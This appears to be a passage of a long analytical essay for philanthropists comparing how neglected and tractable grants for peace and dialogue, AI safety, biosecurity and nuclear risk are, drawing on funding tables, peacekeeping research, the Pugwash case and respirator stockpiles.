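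Donors have since made deep cuts. Britain's spending fell by 75%, from an average of $450 million a year in 2016–18 to just over $110 million in 2022–24. Germany cut its contribution by 21% in 2024 and the EU by 13%. Li and colleagues forecast that global spending would fall to about $1.7 billion in 2025, 34% below the 2021–23 average of $2.5 billion. The Guyana Inquirer later reported preliminary OECD figures showing that American aid of all kinds fell from about $63 billion in 2024 to just under $29 billion in 2025. That total doesn't show what happened to peace programmes, but it makes the forecast look plausible. Peace operations have also shrunk, to 78,633 people at the end of 2025, about half as many as in 2016, according to Developments Today's *Peacekeeping is shrinking as the world's conflicts remain severe*.

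If returns are logarithmic, a 34% cut makes the next dollar about 50% more valuable. But Li and colleagues suggest that peace spending may achieve little below some threshold. The UN and the World Bank estimated in 2018 that effective prevention would take $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year, three to eight times what Li and colleagues think donors spent in 2023. If there is such a threshold, the cuts may have made an extra dollar less valuable, because it now goes to an effort too small to work. Li and colleagues don't settle the question, and they point out that donors also spread their money over too many countries. This matters less for great-power war, because the aid goes mostly to fragile states and very little of it concerns relations between Washington and Beijing.

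Foundations spend less than governments but have more freedom to choose what they fund. In 2017, 330 foundations made peace and security grants worth $435.4 million, according to Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019). The 2014 total was $357 million, according to an earlier edition by the Peace and Security Funders Group and Foundation Center. The 2017 total includes $27 million for national security, foreign policy and diplomacy, and only $0.7 million for peace negotiations. The index's three main headings add up to $548.5 million, but one grant can count under several headings, so the overall total is the better figure for donors to use.

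These figures predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and so does a later edition, Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2020). A more recent count, Cause IQ's *Grants for world peace organizations*, finds $158.5 million in grants to 387 organisations. This total doesn't show that funding has collapsed since 2017, because Cause IQ uses only electronic tax filings and counts only grants to groups it classes as peace or international security organisations. It would miss a university's project on nuclear weapons, for example.

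The narrowest total is for unofficial diplomacy. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropic funding for backchannel dialogues involving the US is $1 million to $4 million a year. Founders Pledge is one of the largest funders of these dialogues and seeks donations for them, so it is well placed to know the figure but also has an interest in a small one. The estimate leaves out government funding and dialogues that don't involve Americans, such as talks between China and India.

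| What counts as the field | Annual spending | Increase from an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| US military, 2021 | $801 billion | 0.0001% |
| Government aid for peacebuilding and prevention, average for 2021–23 | $2.5 billion | 0.04% |
| Part of that aid spent outside acute crises, 2023 | $635–845 million | 0.12–0.16% |
| Foundation grants for peace and security, 2017 | $435 million | 0.23% |
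| Foundation grants for national security, foreign policy and diplomacy, 2017 | $27 million | 3.7% |
| Philanthropy for unofficial dialogues involving the US | $1–4 million | 25–100% |

Peace looks at least 600 times as neglected if the donor uses the last row instead of the second. The donor's estimates of scale and tractability have to cover the same scope as the chosen row. For example, Ord's estimate of 1.7 percentage points for great-power war should be paired with a total that includes government diplomacy.

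A compromise is to count each budget in proportion to how closely it substitutes for the grant. With illustrative weights, a donor might count all of a $4 million dialogue budget, half of the $27 million for foreign policy and 1% of the $2.5 billion in aid. The total would be $42.5 million, so an extra $1 million would increase it by 2.4%. The weights are subjective, but anyone who disagrees with them can see them and change them.

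### The funders of AI safety

AI safety has a much more recent count. Manifund, a platform that hosts and funds projects, updated its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) on 1 November. The bulletin covers the main philanthropic funders.

| Funder | Description | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409M | $1,000M |
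| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | No figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | $0 | $45M |
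| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast grants for urgent gaps | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Academic research | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Small grants, many to newcomers | About $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German fund for individuals and new groups | No figure | $10M |
| Manifund | Open platform for projects | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1M | $4M |
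| **Total** | | **About $570M** | **About $1,850M** |

The totals are less precise than they look. Some money appears in two rows, for example when one fund gives through another's platform. Manifund warns of this but doesn't expect it to change the overall picture. That seems right, because removing the four rows most likely to repeat money from elsewhere (Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) would lower the 2026 total by less than 4%.

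Coefficient's row is a much bigger problem because its $1 billion allocation for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including biosecurity. The 2025 figure combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. If $600 million of the 2026 allocation goes to AI, for example, the total for the field falls to about $1.45 billion.

Coefficient may not spend the full billion this year. It is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to an interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026). About half of that is a one-off allocation to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other half has to cover farm animals and everything else as well as catastrophic risks.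 Perhaps one of the figures is rounded, or some of the allocation is promised for later years.

Other rows are also uncertain. The $200 million for Longview comes from a target in recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by November the foundation still hadn't published a list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which covers AI safety.

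In the other direction, the table leaves out smaller funders and Nvidia's October pledge of computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research. It covers only philanthropic funders, so it also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A donor should count both those teams and the diplomats in the peace total, or neither.

Even with these corrections, the field is growing very fast. Taken at face value, growth from $570 million to $1.85 billion cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than two-thirds if returns are logarithmic. If the forecast 34% cut in peace aid also happened, peace has become about five times more neglected relative to AI safety. That figure is too high for a donor considering talks between the US and China, because the cuts were to aid for fragile states and part of the growth in AI funding comes from Coefficient's broader category.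 But comparisons from before 2026 probably overstate how neglected AI safety is.

If money arrives faster than people who can use it, extra dollars lose value even faster than the curve implies. The funders in the table have about 140 full-time staff, or one for every $13 million they expect to give this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63 million, in a process that its chief executive said had caused confusion and delays. But a $1 million round by Manifund's offshoot grantmaking.ai drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the money was enough for 33. So small projects still seem able to use more money, though the round provides little evidence about whether someone could spend another $500 million well.

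AI safety also has niches as small as unofficial diplomacy. The Corrigibility Research Fund, for research on AI systems that accept correction, had awarded only about $207,000 by the end of September, though other funders and AI companies may pay for similar research. Comparing the $1 million to $4 million for dialogues with the whole $1.85 billion for AI safety is as unfair as comparing all diplomacy with one AI niche. Some of the AI safety money also goes to cooperation between countries. Astralis, for instance, funds international cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China, so a donor could count the same grant as either peace promotion or AI safety.

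### Biosecurity and nuclear weapons

Founders Pledge estimates philanthropic funding for catastrophic biosecurity, meaning work on the worst pandemics and biological attacks, at "tens to low hundreds of millions" of dollars a year. An extra $1 million would be a 3% increase at $30 million and a 0.3% increase at $300 million, so neglectedness could differ tenfold within that range. Coefficient's catastrophic-risk budget includes some of this money, so a donor who assigns the whole $1 billion to AI and also uses the biosecurity estimate counts some biosecurity funding twice.

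Governments spend far more on vaccines, laboratories and disease surveillance, mostly to deal with ordinary outbreaks. Some of this spending would also help against an engineered pathogen. An estimate of government spending on biosecurity therefore depends on a discount like Clare's 5%, and a donor should try more than one value for it.

Work on nuclear risk has lost much of its philanthropic funding. The MacArthur Foundation, which gave $26 million to peace and security work of all kinds in 2017, decided to stop funding nuclear work. Founders Pledge's guide *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, written in the second year of the war in Ukraine, estimated that this would reduce total philanthropic funding for the field to about $30 million a year. The 2017 index had counted $48.1 million in nuclear grants, so the decline is about 40%, although the two sources may define the field differently.

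Thirty million dollars is less than 2% of what the AI funders expect to give this year. As with peace funding, governments have much larger budgets. The US State Department spends about $90 million a year on a programme to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and the armed forces spend far more on keeping nuclear weapons secure and usable.

Founders Pledge argues that funders have especially neglected what happens after the first nuclear weapon explodes, including ways to stop a limited exchange from growing into an all-out war. It suggests that funders may have avoided the subject for ideological reasons. If so, some of the best projects may still need money. But an area can also receive little money because funders examined it and found little worth supporting, so low funding is only a reason to look more closely.

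### Money about to arrive

Spending in 2026 may be a poor guide to spending over the life of a grant. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would add $1.85 billion a year, enough to double the field's spending and halve the value of an extra dollar.

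The value of Anthropic's part of this money depends on its share price. The company has committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, employees have pledged shares of their own, and Anthropic matches each pledged share with up to three more. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the three together at about $136 billion at the flotation price of $83 on 18 November, and $144 billion at the closing price of $87.64 five days later. An earlier estimate, at about $95 a share, was $156 billion.

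According to Canelakes, the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 two sessions later. By the same arithmetic, each $10 change in the share price adds or removes about $16 billion. Anthropic's board can also add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% rise in value. The first such rise would take the share price to about $124.50.

Separately, the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October at the last private price. At the flotation price it was worth $112 billion, a rise of about 40% in a month. But the pledge isn't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom.

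Little of this money will reach charities soon. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on to charities. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable.

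The OpenAI Foundation gives away very little of its wealth. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 but made only about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 0.02% of its assets, whereas Ransohoff's estimate assumes 10%. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing, says the foundation has since increased its giving, with $1 billion in new grant commitments over the past eight months and several hundred million dollars already paid. Even that rate is under 1% of assets a year. If 1% of the whole $370 billion were given away each year, the total would be $3.7 billion, a tenth of Ransohoff's figure.

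Much of the money will go to other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the company's fund might make large donations to traditional non-profits or pay specific groups of people directly, for example in response to AI's effects on jobs. The OpenAI Foundation also funds medical research and civil society. A donor who adds the whole windfall to AI safety's budget is including money meant for other purposes, like someone who counts the defence budget as spending on peace. Some of the money could go to diplomacy instead. A thousandth of $37 billion, or $37 million, would be at least nine times what Founders Pledge says dialogues involving the US receive.

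Ignoring the windfall is also a mistake, especially for a grant that runs for several years. A donor can allow for it by giving each possible total a probability, but should average the value of an extra dollar instead of averaging the totals. Suppose AI safety funding has an even chance of staying at $1.85 billion a year or tripling to $5.55 billion. The average total is $3.7 billion, and at that level an extra dollar is worth half what it is worth today. But an extra dollar keeps its full value if funding stays flat and is worth a third as much if funding triples, so its average value is two-thirds of today's.

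This applies particularly to donors whose own wealth isn't tied to AI. TNW argues that if AI shares fall, the money for scrutinising AI companies will shrink just when the need for scrutiny grows. Whether the need grows depends on why the shares fall, since disappointing technical progress might also make AI less dangerous. Still, researchers need funding in the meantime, and some groups can't rely on Anthropic's employees even in a boom. Astralis, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

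## Judging whether grants can make war less likely

The best evidence about peace work comes from civil wars, where the UN has sent peacekeepers often enough for researchers to compare the results. Unofficial talks between great powers matter more for existential risk, but the evidence about them is much weaker. To estimate tractability, a donor has to decide how far the evidence from civil wars applies to great powers, and judge the talks mostly by how they could prevent war and by a few historical cases.

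### Peacekeeping and prevention

Peacekeepers can reduce killing during a war, shorten it, make the peace that follows last longer and stop the fighting from spreading to neighbouring countries. Most researchers have measured these effects one at a time. *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2019) tries to measure them together, because a war that peacekeepers calm this year may be easier to end a few years later. The paper fits a statistical model to conflicts from 1960 to 2013, then simulates 2001–13 under different UN policies.

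Six countries were in major conflict in 2013. According to the researchers' summary, *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective* (2018), there would have been three or four more if the UN had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001, and only two or three in total if it had sent well-funded missions with strong mandates to most armed conflicts. The second policy would have cost about $17 billion a year, roughly twice what the UN was spending on peacekeeping in 2018.

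Over the 13 years, the ambitious policy would have cost about $200 billion and saved 150,000 lives compared with no peacekeeping, or $1.3 million per death averted. This estimate counts only people killed directly in the fighting, so it leaves out deaths from hunger and disease as well as economic damage. But expanding peacekeeping would not have saved all 150,000 lives, since the missions the UN did send had already saved some of them.

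Simple comparisons of wars with and without peacekeepers can mislead because the UN doesn't choose where to send peacekeepers at random. They will look less effective than they are if they go to the worst wars, and more effective if they go where the fighters are already tired and ready to settle. Still, The Conversation's *UN peacekeeping in Africa is working better than you might think* reports that more than a dozen studies with different data and methods have found that peacekeepers protect civilians. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the statistical research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that scholars should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and start asking how, when and why.

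*UN Peacekeeping is in Decline, What Does this Mean for Global Governance?* (Campbell and Cunningham, 2025) raises a selection problem that matters more for this donor. A mission needs the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the US, China and Russia, so the evidence comes from wars in which the great powers agreed to act. Their support may explain part of the missions' success. The simulated policy would have sent peacekeepers to places such as Syria, where the permanent members were backing opposite sides. Results from Sierra Leone, where violence fell sharply after the UN deployed in 1999, may not apply to such wars.

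Campbell and Cunningham also point out that researchers credit the troops with results that civilian staff and aid agencies may have helped produce. However, the comparison group of conflicts "without peacekeeping" includes some where the UN sent mediators and election monitors but no troops. If the mediators helped, the comparison understates the UN's overall effect.

A private donor pays for advocacy, not for the missions. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a one-in-200 chance of persuading governments to add $1 billion to peacekeeping budgets. The expected increase in budgets is $5 million, which would avert about four battle deaths at the average cost above. The odds are invented and may be optimistic, since the Security Council has not authorised a new peacekeeping mission in more than a decade.

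Economists have estimated much larger benefits from preventing conflict before it starts. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, a 2024 IMF working paper by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, up to $103 in countries where violence has recently died down, and $27 in countries with severe violence.

Their model sorts countries into stages of risk and estimates the chance of moving between them each quarter. In a simplified version, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of still being there three months later. A country with severe violence can't return directly to very low risk. It has to pass through stages in which fighting could easily restart, which the economists call the conflict trap. Preventing one war can therefore avert several later ones, which is why the returns are so high.

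Mueller and colleagues treat a prevention policy as spending that changes these probabilities. The return therefore depends on how much each dollar changes them, which is what a donor wants to know. Suppose a war would cost $10 billion, and a $10 million programme makes it three percentage points less likely. The expected saving is $300 million, or $30 per dollar spent. If the programme lowers the chance by only 0.3 percentage points, the return falls to $3.

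The paper includes some direct evidence about policies. IMF programmes reduced the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points on average, after the economists adjusted for the IMF's tendency to lend to countries already at high risk. That adjustment is difficult, and the IMF has an interest in the answer. The result also concerns loans to governments, which private donors don't make.

### From civil wars to great powers

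Peacekeeping works partly by helping armed groups disarm when neither wants to go first because the other might attack. Peacekeepers stand between them while both disarm. No outside force is strong enough to do this for the US and China, and either government could veto the attempt. Even for wars between ordinary states, Fortna's *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004) described traditional peacekeeping as not well understood.

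The economic mechanisms apply even less well to war between great powers. Mueller and colleagues find that violence becomes more likely when unemployment is high, partly because people with jobs have more to lose by joining a rebellion. Great powers already have standing armies, so they don't need high unemployment to recruit soldiers.

Peacekeeping could still reduce the risk of great-power war indirectly, by containing a civil war that would otherwise draw in rival powers. A donor who relies on this argument should be able to name the civil war and explain why the rivals would agree to a mission. In most cases, it seems better to treat the peacekeeping research as evidence that outsiders can sometimes reduce violence, and to give it very little weight when estimating how a grant would affect relations between the United States and China.

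### How unofficial talks might help

Great powers face a version of the armed groups' problem. One state builds weapons because it feels insecure, its rival sees this as hostile and builds more of its own, and both end up less safe even though neither wanted a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* describes several ways unofficial dialogue might interrupt it. Founders Pledge funds such dialogues but doesn't claim to have proved that they work in these ways.

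People most often suggest that grants could make war less likely by correcting misread intentions. For example, after President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. But Ken Alibek, who worked in the programme and later defected, wrote that the Soviets were sure of secret American work even when their spies could find no evidence of it, so a few visiting scientists seem unlikely to have changed their minds.

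Reassurance is also easy to give. At talks that Founders Pledge helped to fund, Chinese delegates told Americans that China wouldn't make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Suppose an American analyst was already 70% confident of this. If a sincere China would give the reassurance 95% of the time and an insincere one 80%, hearing it should raise that confidence only to 73%. If the delegates instead offered something that could be checked, and a sincere China would pass the check 95% of the time but an insincere one only 20%, confidence should rise to 92%. So a dialogue is much more useful when its claims can be compared with satellite images, trade data or what other delegates have told other groups.

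Delegates also learn by observing who attends, who defers to whom and whose objections end a discussion. Organisers on both sides expect participants to brief their governments afterwards, and intelligence officers sometimes attend. Passing information to governments is part of the purpose, since the information can't otherwise affect policy.

Many organisers also hope that personal contact will reduce hostility. Founders Pledge cites a review of many studies which found that people who have more contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced. The average correlation was −0.215, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. The theory grew out of research on racial prejudice in settings such as student housing, and states can have real conflicts of interest even when their citizens like each other. Founders Pledge sensibly gives this research little weight.

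Unofficial experts can also draft solutions that diplomats lack the time or technical knowledge to work out. Around 1960, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about how to tell secret nuclear tests from earthquakes, and the Soviets objected to foreign inspectors on their territory. Participants in the Pugwash conferences, which had brought scientists from both sides together since 1957, proposed sealed seismic detectors that would need no inspectors. The two governments never used them, but President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited the idea with helping to break the deadlock before the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

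Officials can also use a dialogue to test ideas. If a minister formally proposes an idea and the other side rejects it, the rejection may damage the official talks. A retired ambassador can mention the same idea over dinner, and if the reaction is bad, both governments can act as if no one had raised it.

A series of meetings can also create a group of experts who know their counterparts and later advise or join their governments. The group may outlast an election that ends official talks, so the next administration doesn't have to start again. This benefit is real but very hard to trace. Henry Kissinger, for example, attended several Pugwash meetings. During a 1967 visit to Prague that came about through Pugwash, a Czech contact told him that the Soviets feared an American rapprochement with China. Kissinger later helped bring about that rapprochement. Founders Pledge doesn't credit Pugwash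 with this, because any national security adviser might have spotted the opportunity once Soviet and Chinese troops were shooting at each other.

Founders Pledge found one attempt to measure the effect of combining official and unofficial diplomacy. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt compared efforts to mediate conflicts, and his results suggest that using both is about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. But unofficial talks may be easier to arrange when the parties already want to settle, so they could be associated with success even if they contributed nothing.

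### Pugwash and missile defence

The best-studied possible success is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It limited the US and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, and stayed in force until the US withdrew in 2002. Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) examines whether the Pugwash meetings of scientists helped bring it about.

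American scientists had concluded that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely. They reasoned that the cheapest response to a rival's defences is to build more missiles, and that defences give an advantage to whoever strikes first. If each side has 1,000 warheads and can intercept 100, a surprise attack that destroys 900 enemy warheads leaves only 100 for retaliation, and the attacker's defences can stop them all. In a crisis, each side might therefore feel pressure to attack before the other does.

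If Pugwash mattered, it was because American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists of this argument, the Soviet scientists passed it on to their leaders, and the leaders became more willing to accept limits as a result. The evidence for the first step is strong. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Two of the Americans who met him before and after thought these meetings had caused the change.

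Trust seems to have been essential. When the conferences began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear strategy. Over several years they came to know each other well enough to meet privately, and much of the persuasion happened at these smaller meetings. A Soviet scientist could have read the same argument in an American journal, but it would have focused on American interests, and he would have had less reason to believe the author cared about Soviet security.

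There is less evidence that the conferences influenced the Soviet government. Some Soviet participants had personal or institutional links to members of the country's arms control commission, and through them to the general secretary, Leonid Brezhnev. The government also watched the conferences closely. In 1967 its leaders noticed that a leading scientist in their own delegation favoured limits on missile defence while a military official opposed them. But there is very little direct evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders. Soviet secrecy could explain this gap, so the gap is at most weak evidence against the theory.

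Timing may have mattered as much as access. Soviet leaders wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with the US, and they doubted whether missile defence would work, so the scientists were pushing for a policy their leaders already had reasons to like. This makes it more plausible that the scientists succeeded, but also that the leaders would have agreed without them.

Martin considers two explanations about equally likely. In the first, all the leaders' technical advisers had given up on missile defence, so the Soviet Union lost almost nothing by agreeing to a treaty and the scientists' argument was unnecessary. In the second, the leaders were still hopeful about the technology, and the argument was crucial in persuading them to abandon it. Even then, they might have heard it from American officials during the negotiations, or from Soviet critics who had never been to Pugwash.

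A rough calculation gives about a 25% chance that Pugwash made the difference. It multiplies Martin's 50% chance that the leaders needed persuading by an assumed 70% chance that the scientists' argument reached them and changed their minds, and an assumed 70% chance that nobody else would have persuaded them in time. Martin doesn't give an overall probability, but in places sounds more than 25% confident. One reader of the study complained that it refers to "very large effects" while leaving a 50% chance that the leaders would have agreed anyway.

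The treaty's value is also uncertain. Martin thinks it had only a small direct effect on the arms race. The Soviet arsenal kept growing after 1972, and neither country had near-term plans for a defence that could stop a full-scale attack. The larger benefit was probably diplomatic, because the wider agreement that included the treaty was the first of its kind between the two countries and made later talks easier.

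Another objection, from a doctoral student of arms control history, was that the study chose Pugwash because it had succeeded. Martin replied that the study was meant to find out how much a dialogue can achieve at its best, not what a typical one achieves. That's a fair defence if a few large successes account for most of the value of dialogues, but a donor also needs to know how rare those successes are. Nobody appears to have compiled a list of all the major dialogues, including the failures.

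Martin and Founders Pledge are also not independent sources, because both rely heavily on *Unarmed Forces*, a book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, for what happened inside the Soviet government. Stephen Clare, whose estimates of war risk appear earlier, supervised Martin's study and had already written in favour of Track II dialogue for Founders Pledge.

It is unclear whether these lessons apply to China. Evangelista argues that the concentration of power in the Soviet Union helped outsiders, because an idea with the general secretary's support could prevail despite strong opposition from the military. China also has a general secretary and a Politburo, and power has become more concentrated under Xi Jinping. But concentrated power helps only if someone at the dialogue can reach the people who hold it. Pugwash also started when there was almost no other contact, while a new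 US–China dialogue today would join several existing ones. If they all reach the same few officials, another one adds much less.

### Hotlines and back channels

Crisis communication is a narrower goal than better relations, because it only has to prevent a war that neither side wants. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. Their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, though no one can know what they would have done without it.

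A hotline only helps if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The main argument for also keeping unofficial contacts is that retired officials and scientists may still be able to pass on a message when serving officials refuse to speak as a sign of displeasure.

Founders Pledge describes a case from 2020 in which this may have happened. Parts of the Chinese military apparently believed the US was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials signalled their fear through unofficial dialogues, and that the message reached the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, then called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming.

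The call is well known, but the evidence for the dialogues' role rests partly on this one person's memory. American intelligence might have noticed the alarm anyway, and China might not have acted on it. If the account is right, Americans learned of the misunderstanding through the dialogues, and a serving general could then correct it over the official telephone line.

### Measuring wars that did not happen

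Suppose that a programme halves the yearly chance of a great-power war, from 1% to 0.5%. Even an effect this large would be very hard to detect. The chance of 20 years without such a war would be 90% with the programme and 82% without it. A donor who began 50% confident that the programme works should be only 52.5% confident after 20 peaceful years. Peace would have to last about 600 years for the evidence to favour the programme by 20 to one.

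Comparing countries doesn't reliably show whether dialogues make war less likely. There is only one relationship between the US and China, so we can't observe it both with and without a dialogue. Past relationships are a poor control group because dialogues don't start at random. Even if dialogues had no effect, they could be associated with danger if funders set them up when tension is rising, or with peace if governments allow them only when relations are improving.

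Delays make the effect of a grant even harder to judge. Fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the treaty on missile defence, and in that time the Soviet Union changed its leader and the US had four presidents. An evaluator in 1962 would have found that the scientists got on well, but no treaty had been signed.

Evaluators can get around part of this problem by measuring earlier steps, such as whether participants changed their minds or officials asked for a briefing. But these steps matter only if they lower the risk of war, and experts disagree about what does. People who worry most about the security dilemma think reassurance calms a frightened rival, while those who put more faith in deterrence worry that it encourages an ambitious one. The same disagreement affects how people judge the 1972 treaty, which looks like a success to someone who thinks peace depended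 on both sides being vulnerable. But some scholars argue that many American policymakers never accepted this idea and kept looking for an advantage.

A donor doesn't have to settle the debate but should allow for it. Someone who is 70% confident that a dialogue's main effect would be helpful, and 30% confident that it would be equally harmful, should count only 40% of the benefit. (Checking a particular grant for harm is a separate step.)

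### Funding channels that will probably fail

Supporters of dialogue can reasonably reply that a session can be worth funding even if it will probably achieve nothing. In Founders Pledge's experience, a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, while the decisions it might influence affect hundreds of millions of people.

Suppose a donor pays $2 million for a series of ten sessions at $200,000 each, and the series has a one-in-100 chance of leading to a change that makes great-power war one percentage point less likely this century. If such a war would kill 10 million people, the grant saves 1,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $2,000. With a one-in-1,000 chance of success, it saves 100 lives at $20,000 each. Even at the lower odds, a donor who cares about preventing war for its own sake might well be interested.

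The effect on existential risk is far smaller. In the earlier worked example, making war one percentage point less likely reduced existential risk by about one in 5,600. A one-in-100 chance of achieving this gives an expected reduction of about one in 560,000, and a one-in-1,000 chance gives about one in 5.6 million. Whether these are good results for $2 million depends on what the same money could do elsewhere, so we can't settle the comparison by showing that dialogue is cheap.

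The reply also depends on the basis for the one-in-100 chance. If four of 100 serious dialogues had apparently succeeded, and each of those four had a 25% chance of having made the difference, the average chance would be one in 100. But these counts are invented, because the list of dialogues doesn't exist. A full percentage point is also a large effect to expect from one agreement, given how little Martin thinks the 1972 treaty did directly. Donors who can't defend a probability even this roughly could justify almost any meeting by imagining a large enough war.

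A particular dialogue may have much better or worse odds than the average. Pugwash is only one case, but it helps in estimating those odds. The conferences had well-connected participants, frequent contact and a proposal that leaders were already inclined to accept. A dialogue with none of these probably has odds far below one in 100.

### What to ask a grantee

If an organiser promises "senior figures", the donor should first ask who came last time, how many of them had come before, and which of them could get a minister or a general to return a call. Participants on the two sides should be of similar rank, since important people are more likely to attend if their counterparts are important too. On the American side, it helps to have people trusted by both political parties, because one party's former officials may lose their access after an election.

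High fees aren't necessarily a bad sign. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more freely afterwards, so the dinners may be more useful than the panels. Good hotels and business-class flights can also attract people who wouldn't otherwise come. But an organiser who makes this argument should be able to give an example of something a participant learned from the informal conversations.

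The donor should then ask whom the participants brief, on both sides, and how soon. Naming the government offices that received briefings after the last session, and what they asked, is a better answer than pointing to a report on a website. Because a false claim that reaches a minister may be worse than no claim, the organiser should also explain how the team checks what it hears, for example by debriefing participants together and comparing their accounts with other sources.

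Organisers often find it hard to say what decision a grant could change. Examples include whether two navies agree on rules for close encounters or whether a government gives notice of missile tests, but "better mutual understanding" isn't a decision. For each decision, the donor can ask who makes it, when it is due and why that person might be open to persuasion. A vague answer should lower the estimated chance of success, but it needn't rule out a grant, because some of the most valuable effects will be unplanned.

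Finally, the organiser should say before the first meeting what would count as failure. An organiser who can't name any result that would justify stopping is asking the donor to fund the meetings for their own sake. Reasonable signs of failure after two years would be that the most senior participants had stopped coming, that delegates still only read out prepared statements, or that no official on one side had asked for a briefing. The absence of war can't be the test, because peace will probably continue however the meetings go. Trust takes time to build, so the donor might commit money for several years but make the later payments depend on whether these signs appear.

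## Judging whether grants can reduce AI and biological risk directly

Donors can measure some direct results of threat-specific work, but they still have to guess at part of its effect on existential risk. A technician can find out in an afternoon whether a respirator leaks, but the test doesn't show how much the respirator reduces existential risk. Threat-specific work looks much easier to judge than diplomacy because nobody can observe a war that a dialogue prevented.

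Biology offers the most concrete things to buy. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for philanthropists, recommends preparing for the worst cases, because the deadliest pandemics do more harm than many smaller ones combined and governments neglect them most. It also recommends defences that work against any pathogen, since nobody knows which one an attacker would choose. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team has a plan along these lines, *The four pillars*. Its first three parts are protective equipment, cleaner buildings and early detection, which the team thinks could give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. (The fourth is medical treatment, such as vaccines made after an outbreak begins.)

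### Respirators and cleaner air

The plan's preferred equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters that typically lets through less than 1% of airborne particles. It costs $20 to $40, compared with about $1 for a disposable N95, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. But the respirator lasts for thousands of shifts, and the facepiece can often be stored for ten years.

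In 2022 the US government's stockpile held about 540 million N95s. If each of the 50 million or so essential workers used one a day, the stockpile would last less than 11 days. The great majority of the stockpiled respirators were still disposable in January 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025). The Federation wants the government to require employers that take federal preparedness money to keep a reusable respirator for every critical worker.

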